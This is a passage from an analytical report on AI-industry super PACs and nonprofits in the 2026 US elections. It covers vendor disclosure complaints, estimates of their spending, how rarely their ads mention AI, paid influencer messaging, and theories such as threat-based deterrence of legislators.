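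The complaint argues that no new company could plausibly do everything the super PACs said they were paying for. Think Big listed research, polling, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages, several kinds of consulting, and payment-processing fees. Lantern had no other client in federal records, and Summit Ridge's only other known client was American Mission Florida. The Center infers from this that the companies exist to pass money to the firms that actually produce the ads and buy the airtime. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny.

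Whether this broke the law depends on the relationship between the super PACs and the two companies. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list its media firm's subvendors, the businesses the firm hired to do the work. The firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Later cases limited that permission. Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide the company's link to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. The FEC reached settlements in both cases.

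The evidence against the AI super PACs is weaker in one respect than in the Jenkins and Bachmann cases, where the FEC knew who had received the hidden money. The complaint does not identify any concealed vendor or say who owns Lantern and Summit Ridge. Its circumstantial evidence makes it hard to believe that the two companies were ordinary firms looking for business, but it doesn't prove that they did no work. This could matter because in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee, MAGA PAC, partly on the view that a committee must name subvendors only if the company it pays is a mere conduit. Lantern might pass that test if it chose and supervised the vendors itself. Campaign Legal Center considers the test wrong and was challenging the dismissal in court when it filed the new complaint.

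The network could have reported its vendors in more detail, since the lead super PAC's own filing names its law firm, pollster and compliance consultant. Campaign Legal Center suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity, or feared losing work from one party if it learned that they also served a group that helps the other. A committee might also want to hide its pollster and media buyer from opponents, but that would not excuse leaving out the names if the law requires them.

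The super PACs have not publicly denied the allegation, and Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment in October. The law keeps FEC complaint files confidential until a case closes, so any reply the committees sent to the agency would not be public. The FEC has not announced a decision and has lacked a quorum since before it received the complaint.

The missing vendor names do not change the estimate of total spending, because the super PACs reported what they paid the two companies. But without those names, it is harder to check whether the spending was independent. Outsiders cannot look for vendors shared with a campaign when the only recipients listed are two companies that use a mailbox in Nevada.

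### Other records that fill some of the gaps

Broadcasters' political files are the best public source on television issue ads. Federal law requires stations to keep a public record of requests to buy airtime for messages about candidates or national legislative issues. For an issue ad, the file should give the price, the schedule, and the names of the sponsor and its chief officers or directors. A researcher could use these files to estimate what Build American AI and Public First Action spent on television, even if the ads named no candidate and the groups reported nothing to the FEC. But the files are slow to use because stations upload thousands of contracts and invoices, many as scans. Later changes to a purchase can also make the original price wrong.

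Online platforms publish ad libraries, which show the ads themselves, unlike FEC filings, and usually give a range for the cost rather than an exact sum. Koltai used Google's library to study more than 300 video campaigns for and against candidates, and White's site also draws on it. Google's library covers ads that feature candidates, officeholders, parties or ballot measures, so it can miss a general ad about the promise of AI. Meta's also covers ads on social issues. Neither reliably captures payments made directly to influencers.

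Commercial firms such as AdImpact estimate each sponsor's spending from station records and their own monitoring. Their data are the quickest way to compare groups that report to the FEC with groups that don't. The estimates usually cover airtime and online placement, so they miss mail, polling, staff and most production costs. Full access is expensive, so the public relies on the totals that journalists quote.

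Nonprofits' tax returns become available last, but they could settle the largest dispute. A return lists total revenue, grants to other groups and the highest-paid contractors. If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026 even with an extension. The group must give a copy to anyone who asks. The revenue line would show whether the missing $74 million ever arrived. Any other nonprofit that gave the group a grant must list it on its own return, so returns can sometimes identify donors too.

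### A lower and an upper bound

Published totals depend heavily on which groups are counted. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* puts the money behind seven networks at roughly $185 million. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* found that 17 groups had raised more than $237 million by June and spent just over $54 million of it. Campaign Legal Center's total of $180 million covers gifts. None of the three measures spending on the 2026 elections alone, so the table calculates its bounds from each group's figures.

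| Group | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | $37.6M | $140M |
| Public First network | $3.7M | $105M |
| Meta's state committees | $1.9M | $67M |
| Innovation Council Action | $0 | $100M |
| Total | about $43M | about $410M |

The lower bound counts only reported spending that seems to come from AI companies, their executives and staff, or their investors. It assumes that Building the Future drew on the same donors as the rest of its network and that Public First's super PACs spent the gifts they received from AI company staff. It treats none of Public First Action's unnamed donors as AI-linked, which is almost certainly too strict. It also leaves out all issue ads and any money Meta spent after June. Excluding investors' money would lower the bound to about $18 million, assuming Leading the Future spent each donor's money in proportion to what the donor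 gave.

The upper bound assumes that every announced dollar exists, comes from someone with a stake in AI and goes toward politics. It counts all of the more than $140 million that Leading the Future claims. For Public First, it adds the $80 million its nonprofit claimed in June, a further $20 million from Anthropic in July and about $5 million that donors gave directly to the super PACs. It also assumes that Meta's committees spend everything set aside for them and that Innovation Council Action reaches its target, though no public record shows that it did. The bound leaves out the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump on all issues. It covers only announced money, and a nonprofit that announced nothing could have spent any amount.

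The true figure is probably well below the middle of that range. Leading the Future finished October with tens of millions of dollars unspent, and Meta's two largest committees were inactive in June. According to the records, the groups spent at least about $66 million, regardless of who funded them. That figure combines the two networks' independent expenditures with Meta's early spending in Texas and Illinois, and it includes Public First's money from unnamed donors.

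## The advertisements: what they say and how often they mention AI

FEC filings show how much each super PAC spent for or against a candidate, but not what the ads said. Reporters who watched the ads found that those from both networks mostly did not mention AI and were about Donald Trump, immigration raids or health care. The main exception was the House primary in Manhattan, where both networks eventually argued about AI regulation because Alex Bores had written AI legislation. The networks' nonprofits also discussed AI in messages that did not ask for a vote.

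### What voters saw in four campaigns

Leading the Future's network released its first two candidate ads in December 2025. In one, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer running in a Republican primary for a US House seat in Texas. American Mission called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight," according to The Texas Tribune. The ad-tracking firm AdImpact estimated that airing the ad cost about $372,000. Gold reported for CNN, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, that the ad's closest reference to AI was a phrase about "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. Someone who follows AI policy might hear support for AI companies in that phrase, but most viewers probably wouldn't. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary without stating its AI agenda.

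American Mission did much the same for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican. On her website she calls for cutting regulations so that the United States stays ahead of China in AI. In its television ad, American Mission told voters she would "promote and advance American innovation."

The other December ad, from Think Big, attacked Bores over AI regulation. He sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Think Big argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

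Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on that ad. Early in 2026 it spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad about Bores's old job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*. Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said, according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. Bores replied that he never worked on the ICE contract and that he quit because of it, and his campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and the television stations. City & State found that his time at Palantir did overlap with the contract, and that the controversy over it began well before he left. These facts support the claim that Bores worked for a company that served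 ICE, which is weaker than Think Big's claim.

Bores also accused the network of hypocrisy, because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, publicly backs Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, who works for both Leading the Future and Think Big, answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and so had not paid for the ad. Lonsdale cannot have paid for much of the network's election advertising, because other named donors gave all but about $300,000 of the outside money that Citation Needed lists for the network's super PACs. His public support is therefore better evidence for Bores's accusation than his donations are. CNN also corrected Wright's story to say that Palantir's current executives are not among Leading the Future's donors.

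Jobs and Democracy PAC, from the Public First network, at first replied without mentioning AI, telling voters that "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids" were trying to buy the seat. By June both sides were talking about AI, according to News Times' *I got crushed* (2026), a copy of a Los Angeles Times article. Jobs and Democracy PAC presented Bores as a computer engineer who "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, in response. Think Big, whose network opposes such laws, appealed to voters' worries about AI safety to defeat him. It pointed out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, had spent $100,000 for Bores in 2022, and its narrator asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

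In Illinois, Think Big supported former members of Congress Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in safely Democratic districts, where the March primary would in effect decide the winner. Its ads praised their record in Congress, including their votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, according to NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Neither candidate had a voting record on AI, since both had served before Congress took up the subject, but the ads didn't mention their current views on it either.

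Public First's ad for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, is a clearer case of avoidance because AI was already an issue in her race. Foushee sat on a House task force on AI, and her district was arguing over a proposed data center. Her opponent, county commissioner Nida Allam, wanted a moratorium on data centers. Foushee said she personally opposed the local project but trusted local officials to decide. In the final weeks of the race, the Public First network presented her as a progressive who fought immigration raids and held Trump accountable, without mentioning the data center or AI.

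Both networks praised Trump to Republicans and criticized him to Democrats. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who "fought back against MAGA," while its sister committee was promoting Gober as a MAGA warrior. Koltai found the same pattern in Public First's ads in Texas for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat. In Utah, Public First's Republican committee quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy. In Oregon, Public First's network praised Val Hoyle, a Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma."

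### Why there is no reliable percentage

No one seems to have published what share of the two networks' ads or ad spending mentions AI, but reporters have described the pattern in general terms. The Texas Tribune wrote that most of the super PACs' ads "make no explicit mention of artificial intelligence," and News Times reported in June that the networks had "largely shied away" from the subject. Koltai, who studied the most ads, found that they "often do not mention AI at all." NBC News overstated the pattern in February when it reported that the super PACs' ads had not yet referred to AI, because Think Big had attacked Bores over state AI rules two months earlier.

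Several published figures on related ads do not measure how often the two networks' ads mention AI. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that studies political advertising, covers ads that sponsors made or altered with AI tools, whatever their subject. The group had found at least 164 of them by early September. AdImpact's data on data-center ads cover all campaigns and outside groups, and an ad about electricity bills may never mention AI. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reported an analysis that found more than 700 candidates running digital ads about data centers, which is a count of candidates rather than of the two networks' ads.

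Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) comes closer in method. The group, which campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies, searched the closed captions of broadcast ads and had people review each match. It found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress or governor between July 1 and October 30. The search terms it lists include "data center," "big tech" and "surveillance," but not "AI" or "artificial intelligence." It also focused on candidates and a few well-known PACs, so we can learn little from its total about Leading the Future or Public First.

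As a rough guess, well under half of the money the two networks spent on the primaries bought ads that mentioned AI. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million, of which $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to the fight over Bores, and some of the Bores ads were about ICE. The guess assumes that the super PACs rarely mentioned AI in other races, as reporters' descriptions suggest. Because the Bores race was only one of more than fifty, AI would look almost absent from the networks' advertising if measured by the number of races, but fairly common if measured by dollars.

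### How to make a count

A proper count is feasible because the two networks have only seven super PACs between them. Google's political ad library doesn't allow keyword searches, which hampered Tech Oversight Project's search for any ad on a topic, but a researcher who already knows the advertisers can look up each one. Meta's library would add Facebook and Instagram ads. Caption searches would add broadcast ads, though the monitoring service that Tech Oversight Project used doesn't cover every station or record streaming television. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), an online library of ads from ten groups, could fill some gaps, but the organization warns that it cannot catalog every digital ad. Mail and text messages would be the hardest to recover.

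The researcher could then compare the collection with the spending notices that the super PACs filed with the FEC. If a committee reported $500,000 for a candidate and the researcher found ads worth $300,000, the results should list the other $200,000 as unknown. Leaving it out would mean assuming that the missing ads resemble the ones in the collection.

Sponsors often run one script in several lengths, so the researcher should count those versions as one ad and add up their costs. If that still leaves too many ads to watch, she could draw a sample in which each ad's chance of selection is proportional to its cost. The percentage of sampled ads that mention AI would then estimate the percentage of dollars spent on such ads. A simple random sample would contain too many cheap online ads and might miss the few expensive ones that most voters saw.

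How the ads are coded matters more than how they are sampled. One workable scheme uses three labels. An ad is "explicit" if the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appear in speech or on screen, or if it names an AI law, company or product. It is "related" if it raises technology policy without mentioning AI, for example by promising innovation or attacking data centers. Every other ad is "neither." Coders have to watch the ads as well as read transcripts. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) relied on transcripts, so its figure misses references that appear only in pictures.

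Coders also have to ignore what they know about the candidate. The Public First network ran ads for Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Those ads should count only if they mention chips or AI. Keyword searches can mislead too. A search for "tech" would catch the line about Bores and ICE, which is an attack over immigration.

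Three of the ads described above show how much the rules can change the answer.

| Ad | Reported cost | Explicit mention of AI | Explicit or related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big against Bores, on state AI rules | $120,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Think Big against Bores, on ICE | $326,000 | No | No |
| American Mission for Gober | $372,000 | No | Yes |
| Share of ads | | 33% | 67% |
| Share of dollars | | 15% | 60% |

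The dollar share is the cost of the ads that qualify divided by the cost of all the ads:

share = Σ(cᵢ × mᵢ) / Σcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of ad i, and mᵢ is 1 if the ad qualifies and 0 if it doesn't. For these three ads, the result is 15 percent under the strict rule and 60 percent under the loose one. The difference comes entirely from one phrase about technology investment in the Gober ad. A published count should give both numbers.

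The costs need care because the Gober figure is AdImpact's estimate of airtime, while the figures for the Bores ads come from Think Big's reported spending. Where an ad library gives only a range, the researcher could calculate the share first with the low end and then with the high end, and scale the costs to add up to the FEC total for each candidate.

Two people should label every ad independently, preferably without seeing who paid for it. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading when most ads don't mention AI. Suppose each coder marks 15 percent of the ads as explicit. Even if they did so at random, they would agree on about 75 percent of the ads, because 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

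κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of ads the coders agreed on, and pₑ is the share they would be expected to agree on by chance. Coders who agreed on 94 percent of the ads would have a kappa of about 0.76, a little below the 0.8 that many researchers want. They would need to clarify the rules and label the ads again.

Software can do much of the first pass of labeling the ads. *Using AI to Summarize US Presidential Campaign TV Advertisement Videos, 1952–2012* (2025) describes an automated system that transcribed and summarized 9,707 presidential ads, and compares its output with human work. The two AI networks ran far fewer ads, so people could still check every label.

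### The nonprofits' ads and the paid influencers

Any count of how often the ads mention AI should keep the nonprofits separate, because their ads did argue about AI. In February, Public First Action ran an ad in Tennessee supporting two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second would write into law the president's call for a national AI framework, which he made in an order directed against state AI laws. Public First Action opposes preemption, so its support for that bill was odd, though it may have valued other parts of it. Later that month, the group ran an ad warning people in northern New Jersey that Congress could leave them vulnerable to harm from AI. The ad opened with AI-generated women smiling on social media, according to a New York Times report quoted in Currier (2026).

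Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, argued the industry's side and relied heavily on fear of China. It also paid for some messages that viewers could mistake for personal opinion. WIRED reported in the spring of 2026 that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a hostile press release, reprints long passages of the WIRED article.

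The evidence for the campaign is good. SM4, the agency running it, invited the WIRED reporter to take part, and several other creators confirmed that they had received similar offers. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to talk about "why beating China is so important." One sample script, written as though the creator had come across the news herself, began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US." It then had the creator warn that China could get personal data from her and her children and take American jobs.

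In one post, Megan Linke, who makes videos about family life and children's sports, explained how AI helps her stay organized and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US." Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help create jobs. Both women labeled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser. Tech Oversight Project's phrase "undisclosed influencer ads" is therefore only partly accurate, because followers could tell that someone had paid for the posts but not that it was a nonprofit tied to a super PAC network with a stake in AI law.

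A briefing document shows that Build American AI started with left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family, and then sought left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. WIRED's reporting doesn't establish that Build American AI told creators to leave out its name. But the group knew it was paying other people to deliver its messages, and it could have required them to name it regardless of the disclosure rules.

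### Strategy or concealment

The groups say they talk about what voters care about. Brad Carson of Public First told NBC News in February that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind," and that worries about the cost of living and corruption are inseparable from AI. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future said his network uses questionnaires and public records to find the most "pro-innovation" candidates, and that public debate about AI was still young. Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long chosen candidates over one issue and run ads about others. On this view, an ad is meant to win a seat, and a group has no more duty to explain its motives in 30 seconds than any other donor.

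Carson's explanation was reasonable in February but weaker by the fall. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers between January and August, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). The total for the general election was $173 million, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Campaigns would hardly have spent that much on a subject they thought voters ignored. Data centers are a different issue from safety testing, but many voters encountered AI through them.

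Nearly all of those ads were negative. When Axios asked AdImpact for a commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers, the firm couldn't identify one. By then Building the Future, the network's super PAC for supporters of data centers, had been on the air for about two weeks. Unless AdImpact missed its ads, even that committee did not openly defend data centers. The unpopularity of data centers explains the network's silence in the fall better than indifference does. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group critical of corporate political spending, told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

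Public First had less reason to avoid the subject, since 80 percent of adults in a Gallup survey cited by CNN wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. It mentioned AI in its ads for Bores, whose record on AI was his main selling point, but not in its ads for Foushee, whose opponent took a harder line on data centers. Both networks seem to have brought up AI only when they thought it would help them win a race, which is ordinary campaign behavior but also let them shape what voters heard about AI.

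Critics call this concealment, and some overstate it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes the industry's spending as "a heap of dark money," which is largely true of Public First's super PACs but not of Leading the Future's. The networks also did not hide their purpose from anyone who looked into it. They published their positions on AI, and Leading the Future gave its first two candidate ads to CNN before releasing them.

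The charge is stronger when it concerns the people who saw the ads. Public First told the Los Angeles Times that it supported Maloy because she was "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation, but in the ad the paper described, it told Utah voters only that Trump trusted her. Nobody has produced an internal document showing that either network wanted to deceive voters, and wanting to win would also explain their choices. Either way, the effect on viewers was much the same, because neither the groups' names nor most of the ads hinted at AI. Voters in North Carolina did hear that an AI-linked group was paying to support Foushee, but only from her opponent and from Justice Democrats, a progressive group that bought its own ad to tell them.

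## Theories of how outside spending could change a legislator's behaviour

An ad about immigration raids won't persuade anyone to care about AI regulation, so a donor who pays for one to influence AI policy must expect it to work some other way. Political scientists and economists have proposed several ways that political spending could affect legislation. Money might buy legislators' votes (exchange), get the donor a hearing (access), help legislators do what they already wanted to do (subsidy), change who holds the seats (selection), or frighten people who never receive any of it (threat). Researchers would look for influence in a different place under each theory.

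| Mechanism | Where the money should go | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Undecided legislators, around the time of key votes | How the recipients vote |
| Access | Likely winners, especially those with power over the subject | Who gets meetings, and the details of bills |
| Subsidy | Legislators who already agree | How much work allies put in |
| Selection | Friendly candidates in races that money could tip | Who holds the seats |
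| Threat | Attacks on a few visible opponents, and a large reserve | What legislators do when the group has spent nothing on them |

Several mechanisms can operate at once, and the same events often fit more than one. According to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $130 million on the 2024 general elections. It helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and two new senators it had supported, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, later voted for a major cryptocurrency law. Replacing Brown with an ally is selection. Slotkin and Gallego may have voted for the law in return for the industry's support, or they may have favoured it anyway. If another senator voted yes for fear of losing as Brown did, that senator would have been responding to a threat.

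### Exchange and access

The exchange theory treats political money as payment for votes. Its main difficulty is enforcement, since a legislator can take the money and vote as she likes, a donor can promise money and not pay it, and neither can sue. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, review several proposed answers, including that donors and legislators deal with each other for years and want to keep their reputations, and that donors pay some of the money before a vote and the rest afterwards. The economist Thomas Stratmann found that farm groups did give both before and after votes on farm bills, but he estimated that an extra $180 was enough to win a vote in 1985, which Hall and Deardorff say means legislators were practically giving their votes away.

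The ban on coordination prevents super PACs from arranging ads with a campaign, which makes an explicit deal with a legislator harder. They can still reward her after a vote without speaking to her.

Donors also tend to give most to legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes. The access theory's explanation is that donors are paying for a sympathetic legislator's time and effort. But the typical PAC gift has been well under $1,000, which can't buy much of a legislator's time, and legislators regularly invite testimony from think tanks that have no PAC.

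The first objection is weak for the AI networks, since Think Big spent at least $290,000 on each of the eleven sitting members it supported. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, told Michigan Public that such spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes new laws. If he is right, the spending will affect definitions and exemptions more than final votes. Under the access theory, companies should also lobby more as election spending grows. Between January and March 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying, over four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, almost twice as much. But Congress was also paying more attention to AI, which could explain the increases by itself.

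### Subsidy and selection

Hall and Deardorff's own theory starts from the fact that influencing policy takes work. A legislator has to draft proposals, negotiate and build coalitions, and she cares about more issues than her staff can handle. Suppose a senator wants both AI testing rules and cheaper medicines, but her office has time to push only one bill. A group that favors testing rules offers her a draft, a list of expert witnesses and a count of likely votes, and now she can pursue both. In economic terms, the group has relaxed her budget constraint without changing her preferences, so she may appear to be working for the group while pursuing her own goals.

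This theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them. It also means that a study of votes could miss lobbyists' influence completely, because their help goes into bills, amendments and hearings. The theory fits the networks' nonprofits and the companies' lobbyists better than super PACs, since a television ad does no legislative work and at most saves a legislator some hours of fundraising. Leading the Future's launch plan gave policy development to its nonprofits, according to Future Caucus, an organization for younger lawmakers.

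Selection is simpler because it doesn't require any legislator to behave differently. Leading the Future's leaders usually describe their work as selection. They told Axios that they choose candidates "based on their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI."

If selection were the main aim, the money should go to races it could tip. Sledge found that most of the two networks' primary spending did go to contests where the outcome was in doubt. Selection is a weaker explanation for Leading the Future's general-election spending on safe seats.

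The $8.2 million attack on Bores is even harder to explain as selection. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centers, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue the network should have supported Bores. The spending makes more sense as punishment, though the network may have misjudged who would win, since it chose its target in November 2025, seven months before a five-way primary.

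### Threat

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models an official who wants to be reelected and faces groups that can harass her. Her wish for reelection would lead her to choose good policies in every situation if those groups did not exist, but under their pressure she does so only in some. An honest and able official may therefore put off a reform the public needs, even though nobody has bribed her. The paper suggests that the public should make pressure harder to apply and public office more rewarding, and that political parties may exist partly to protect their members from it.

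*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds bribes to a model in which groups influence officials by threatening to punish them. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead," meaning a bribe or a punishment. In the model, the threat of punishment makes public office less attractive to able people. If this is right, some potential sponsors of AI safety bills may never run for office, an effect that would not appear in voting records.

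In most earlier models of campaign contributions, a group offers a candidate money in return for support. In Chamon and Kaplan's *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), the group can also threaten to fund her opponent if she refuses. Suppose a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and would give $10,000 to her opponent if she withdrew her support. Refusing would cost her the $2,000 and give her opponent $10,000, so the offer affects her as much as a $12,000 gift would. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate, because if he refuses, the group will give his rival $10,000 instead of $2,000, a difference of $8,000. By spending $2,000, the group gets as much support as $20,000 in ordinary gifts would buy.

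The threat of funding a legislator's opponent could explain why industries spend so little on elections compared with what they gain from government. The US sugar program was worth more than $1 billion to producers in 1998, but the industry gave only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. Eleven sugar PACs each had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could then give a candidate over a primary and a general election. A House member who crossed the industry therefore risked $110,000 going to her opponent. Across all 435 seats, that risk adds up to $48 million, or 40 times what the sugar PACs actually gave to House candidates. The PACs can use the same reserve to threaten every member because they expect to spend it in very few races.

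Visible spending understates a group's influence if its threats to spend against legislators work. A group has no reason to carry out a threat that has succeeded, so the money never appears in filings, and the same reserve can deter many legislators at once. Contribution limits used to cap the size of these threats. After the 2010 court rulings removed the cap on independent spending, Chamon and Kaplan expected large groups to gain influence and possibly to spend less.

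Leading the Future's lead super PAC ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios, and the network held about $34 million in October, roughly four times what it spent against Bores. Its pattern of support also resembles that of a special interest group, which Chamon and Kaplan describe as caring about one policy and not about who wins. They include any group that gives each party between 25 and 75 percent of its money. Both networks qualify, since about 64 percent of Leading the Future's supportive spending went to Republicans and about 72 percent of Public First's went to Democrats. In the model, such a group gives money to likely winners and relies on threats alone in close races, which is close to what Leading the Future did in the fall. Public First put most of its money into one hard-fought primary, so it behaved more like a group that wanted its candidate to win.

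But the network may have stayed out of close races because its backers had become unpopular. A theory is hard to refute with campaign filings if unspent money counts as evidence for it. Chamon and Kaplan's evidence covers which PACs gave directly to which House candidates between 1984 and 1990, but not what legislators then did. A better test would compare legislators who had reason to fear an attack with similar legislators who didn't.

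### A small model of a safety bill

A threat can work even if the group could never afford to attack everyone who defies it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chamber has 60 members, all of whom privately favor an AI safety bill. A hostile group can afford to attack K = 5 of them and picks its targets at random from the m members who back the bill. An attack costs a legislator 4 points of vote share, and she will accept an expected loss of up to 1 point for the sake of the bill. Once there are at least five backers, each one's risk is K/m, so

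expected loss = 4 × K/m = 20/m

| Members backing the bill | Chance of an attack on each | Expected loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 8% | 0.33 |

Backing the bill is safe once 20 members do so and too risky below that. If 12 members back it, each expects to lose about 1.7 points, so some withdraw. That raises the risk for the others, and members keep withdrawing until none are left. If 25 members back it, each expects to lose only 0.8 points, so others join and the risk falls until all 60 back it.

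Both end points are stable. When nobody backs the bill, the first member to do so would certainly be attacked, so nobody does. When everybody backs it, each member expects to lose a third of a point, so nobody has a reason to withdraw support. The same 60 members, with the same opinions, can end up at either point depending on what they expect each other to do.

The group spends the least when it has the most influence. If no member backs the bill, the group has no one to attack, and it has stopped a bill that every member wanted without buying an ad. If every member backs the bill, the group attacks five of them and the bill still passes. A researcher who measured influence by spending would wrongly conclude that the group had more influence in the second case.

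The threshold is K multiplied by the loss from an attack and divided by the loss a member will accept, here 5 × 4 / 1 = 20. If the group could attack ten members, the threshold would be 40. A donation that pays for more attacks therefore raises the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. If each attack cost as much as the Bores campaign, the network's October reserve would pay for four attacks, and Brockman's money would have paid for three more. With the model's other numbers unchanged, the threshold would be 16 backers without his gift and 28 with it.

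The model's least realistic assumption is that the group picks targets at random. Leading the Future targeted the law's best-known author and reported no spending against Lasher, his co-sponsor. If groups behave this way, lead sponsors bear most of the risk, so it may be harder to find one person to introduce a bill than 20 to sign it. The model also leaves out differences between seats. A legislator who usually wins by 30 points can ignore losing 4 points in November, though not necessarily in a primary. Legislators can escape the bad outcome by coordinating, for example by announcing 20 sponsors on the same day.

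### How ads that never mention AI can still deter

In the model, an attack ad only needs to take votes from the target, and only legislators need to know why the group ran it. A sponsor should therefore choose whatever subject does the most damage, which in a Manhattan Democratic primary might well be a candidate's past work for a company that served ICE. The sponsor can tell legislators its real reason separately.

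At its launch, Leading the Future publicly said it would oppose policies that hold back AI and "those who support that agenda," according to Fortune (2025). When it named Bores as a target that November, it cited his work on the state AI safety bill and promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who got in the way of American leadership on AI, according to Politico. It also planned legislative scorecards, which could show legislators how the group rates them before it buys any ads.

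The network later said it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one New York adopted, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The network supports the final version, which has weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. Legislators elsewhere could reasonably conclude that the network would oppose them for backing an ambitious safety law but not a modest one. If so, the threat would weaken what bills require, and counting the laws that pass would not reveal this effect.

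None of these statements is an admission that the network attacked Bores to scare others. That interpretation comes mainly from observers. Molly White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs were largely "sending a message to other candidates." She expected whichever side won to use its victories as a threat.

Public First's leaders talk openly about deterrence because they say they want to cancel it. Brad Carson told NOTUS that his goal was to free candidates from the fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they took up AI policy. The promise of support works like insurance. In the model, if friendly ads undo half the damage of an attack, the damage falls from 4 points to 2 and the bill becomes safe to support with ten backers instead of 20. A group offering this protection needs only enough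 money to help the five members who are attacked, and if legislators trust it, much of its effect will be as invisible as the threat's.

### Why the threat might fail

An attack can make its target better known. Bores used the network's first announcement to raise money the same day, telling supporters that "Trump mega-donors" wanted to write technology policy (CNBC, 2025). By June the ads, mail and texts from both sides seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field, according to Michigan Public. Carson told Politico he would welcome another fight like it because it drew attention to AI safety. But Bores still lost, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, dismissed such talk as spin. Publicity is also more useful to a state legislator trying to stand out among several candidates than to a member of Congress whose voters already know her name.

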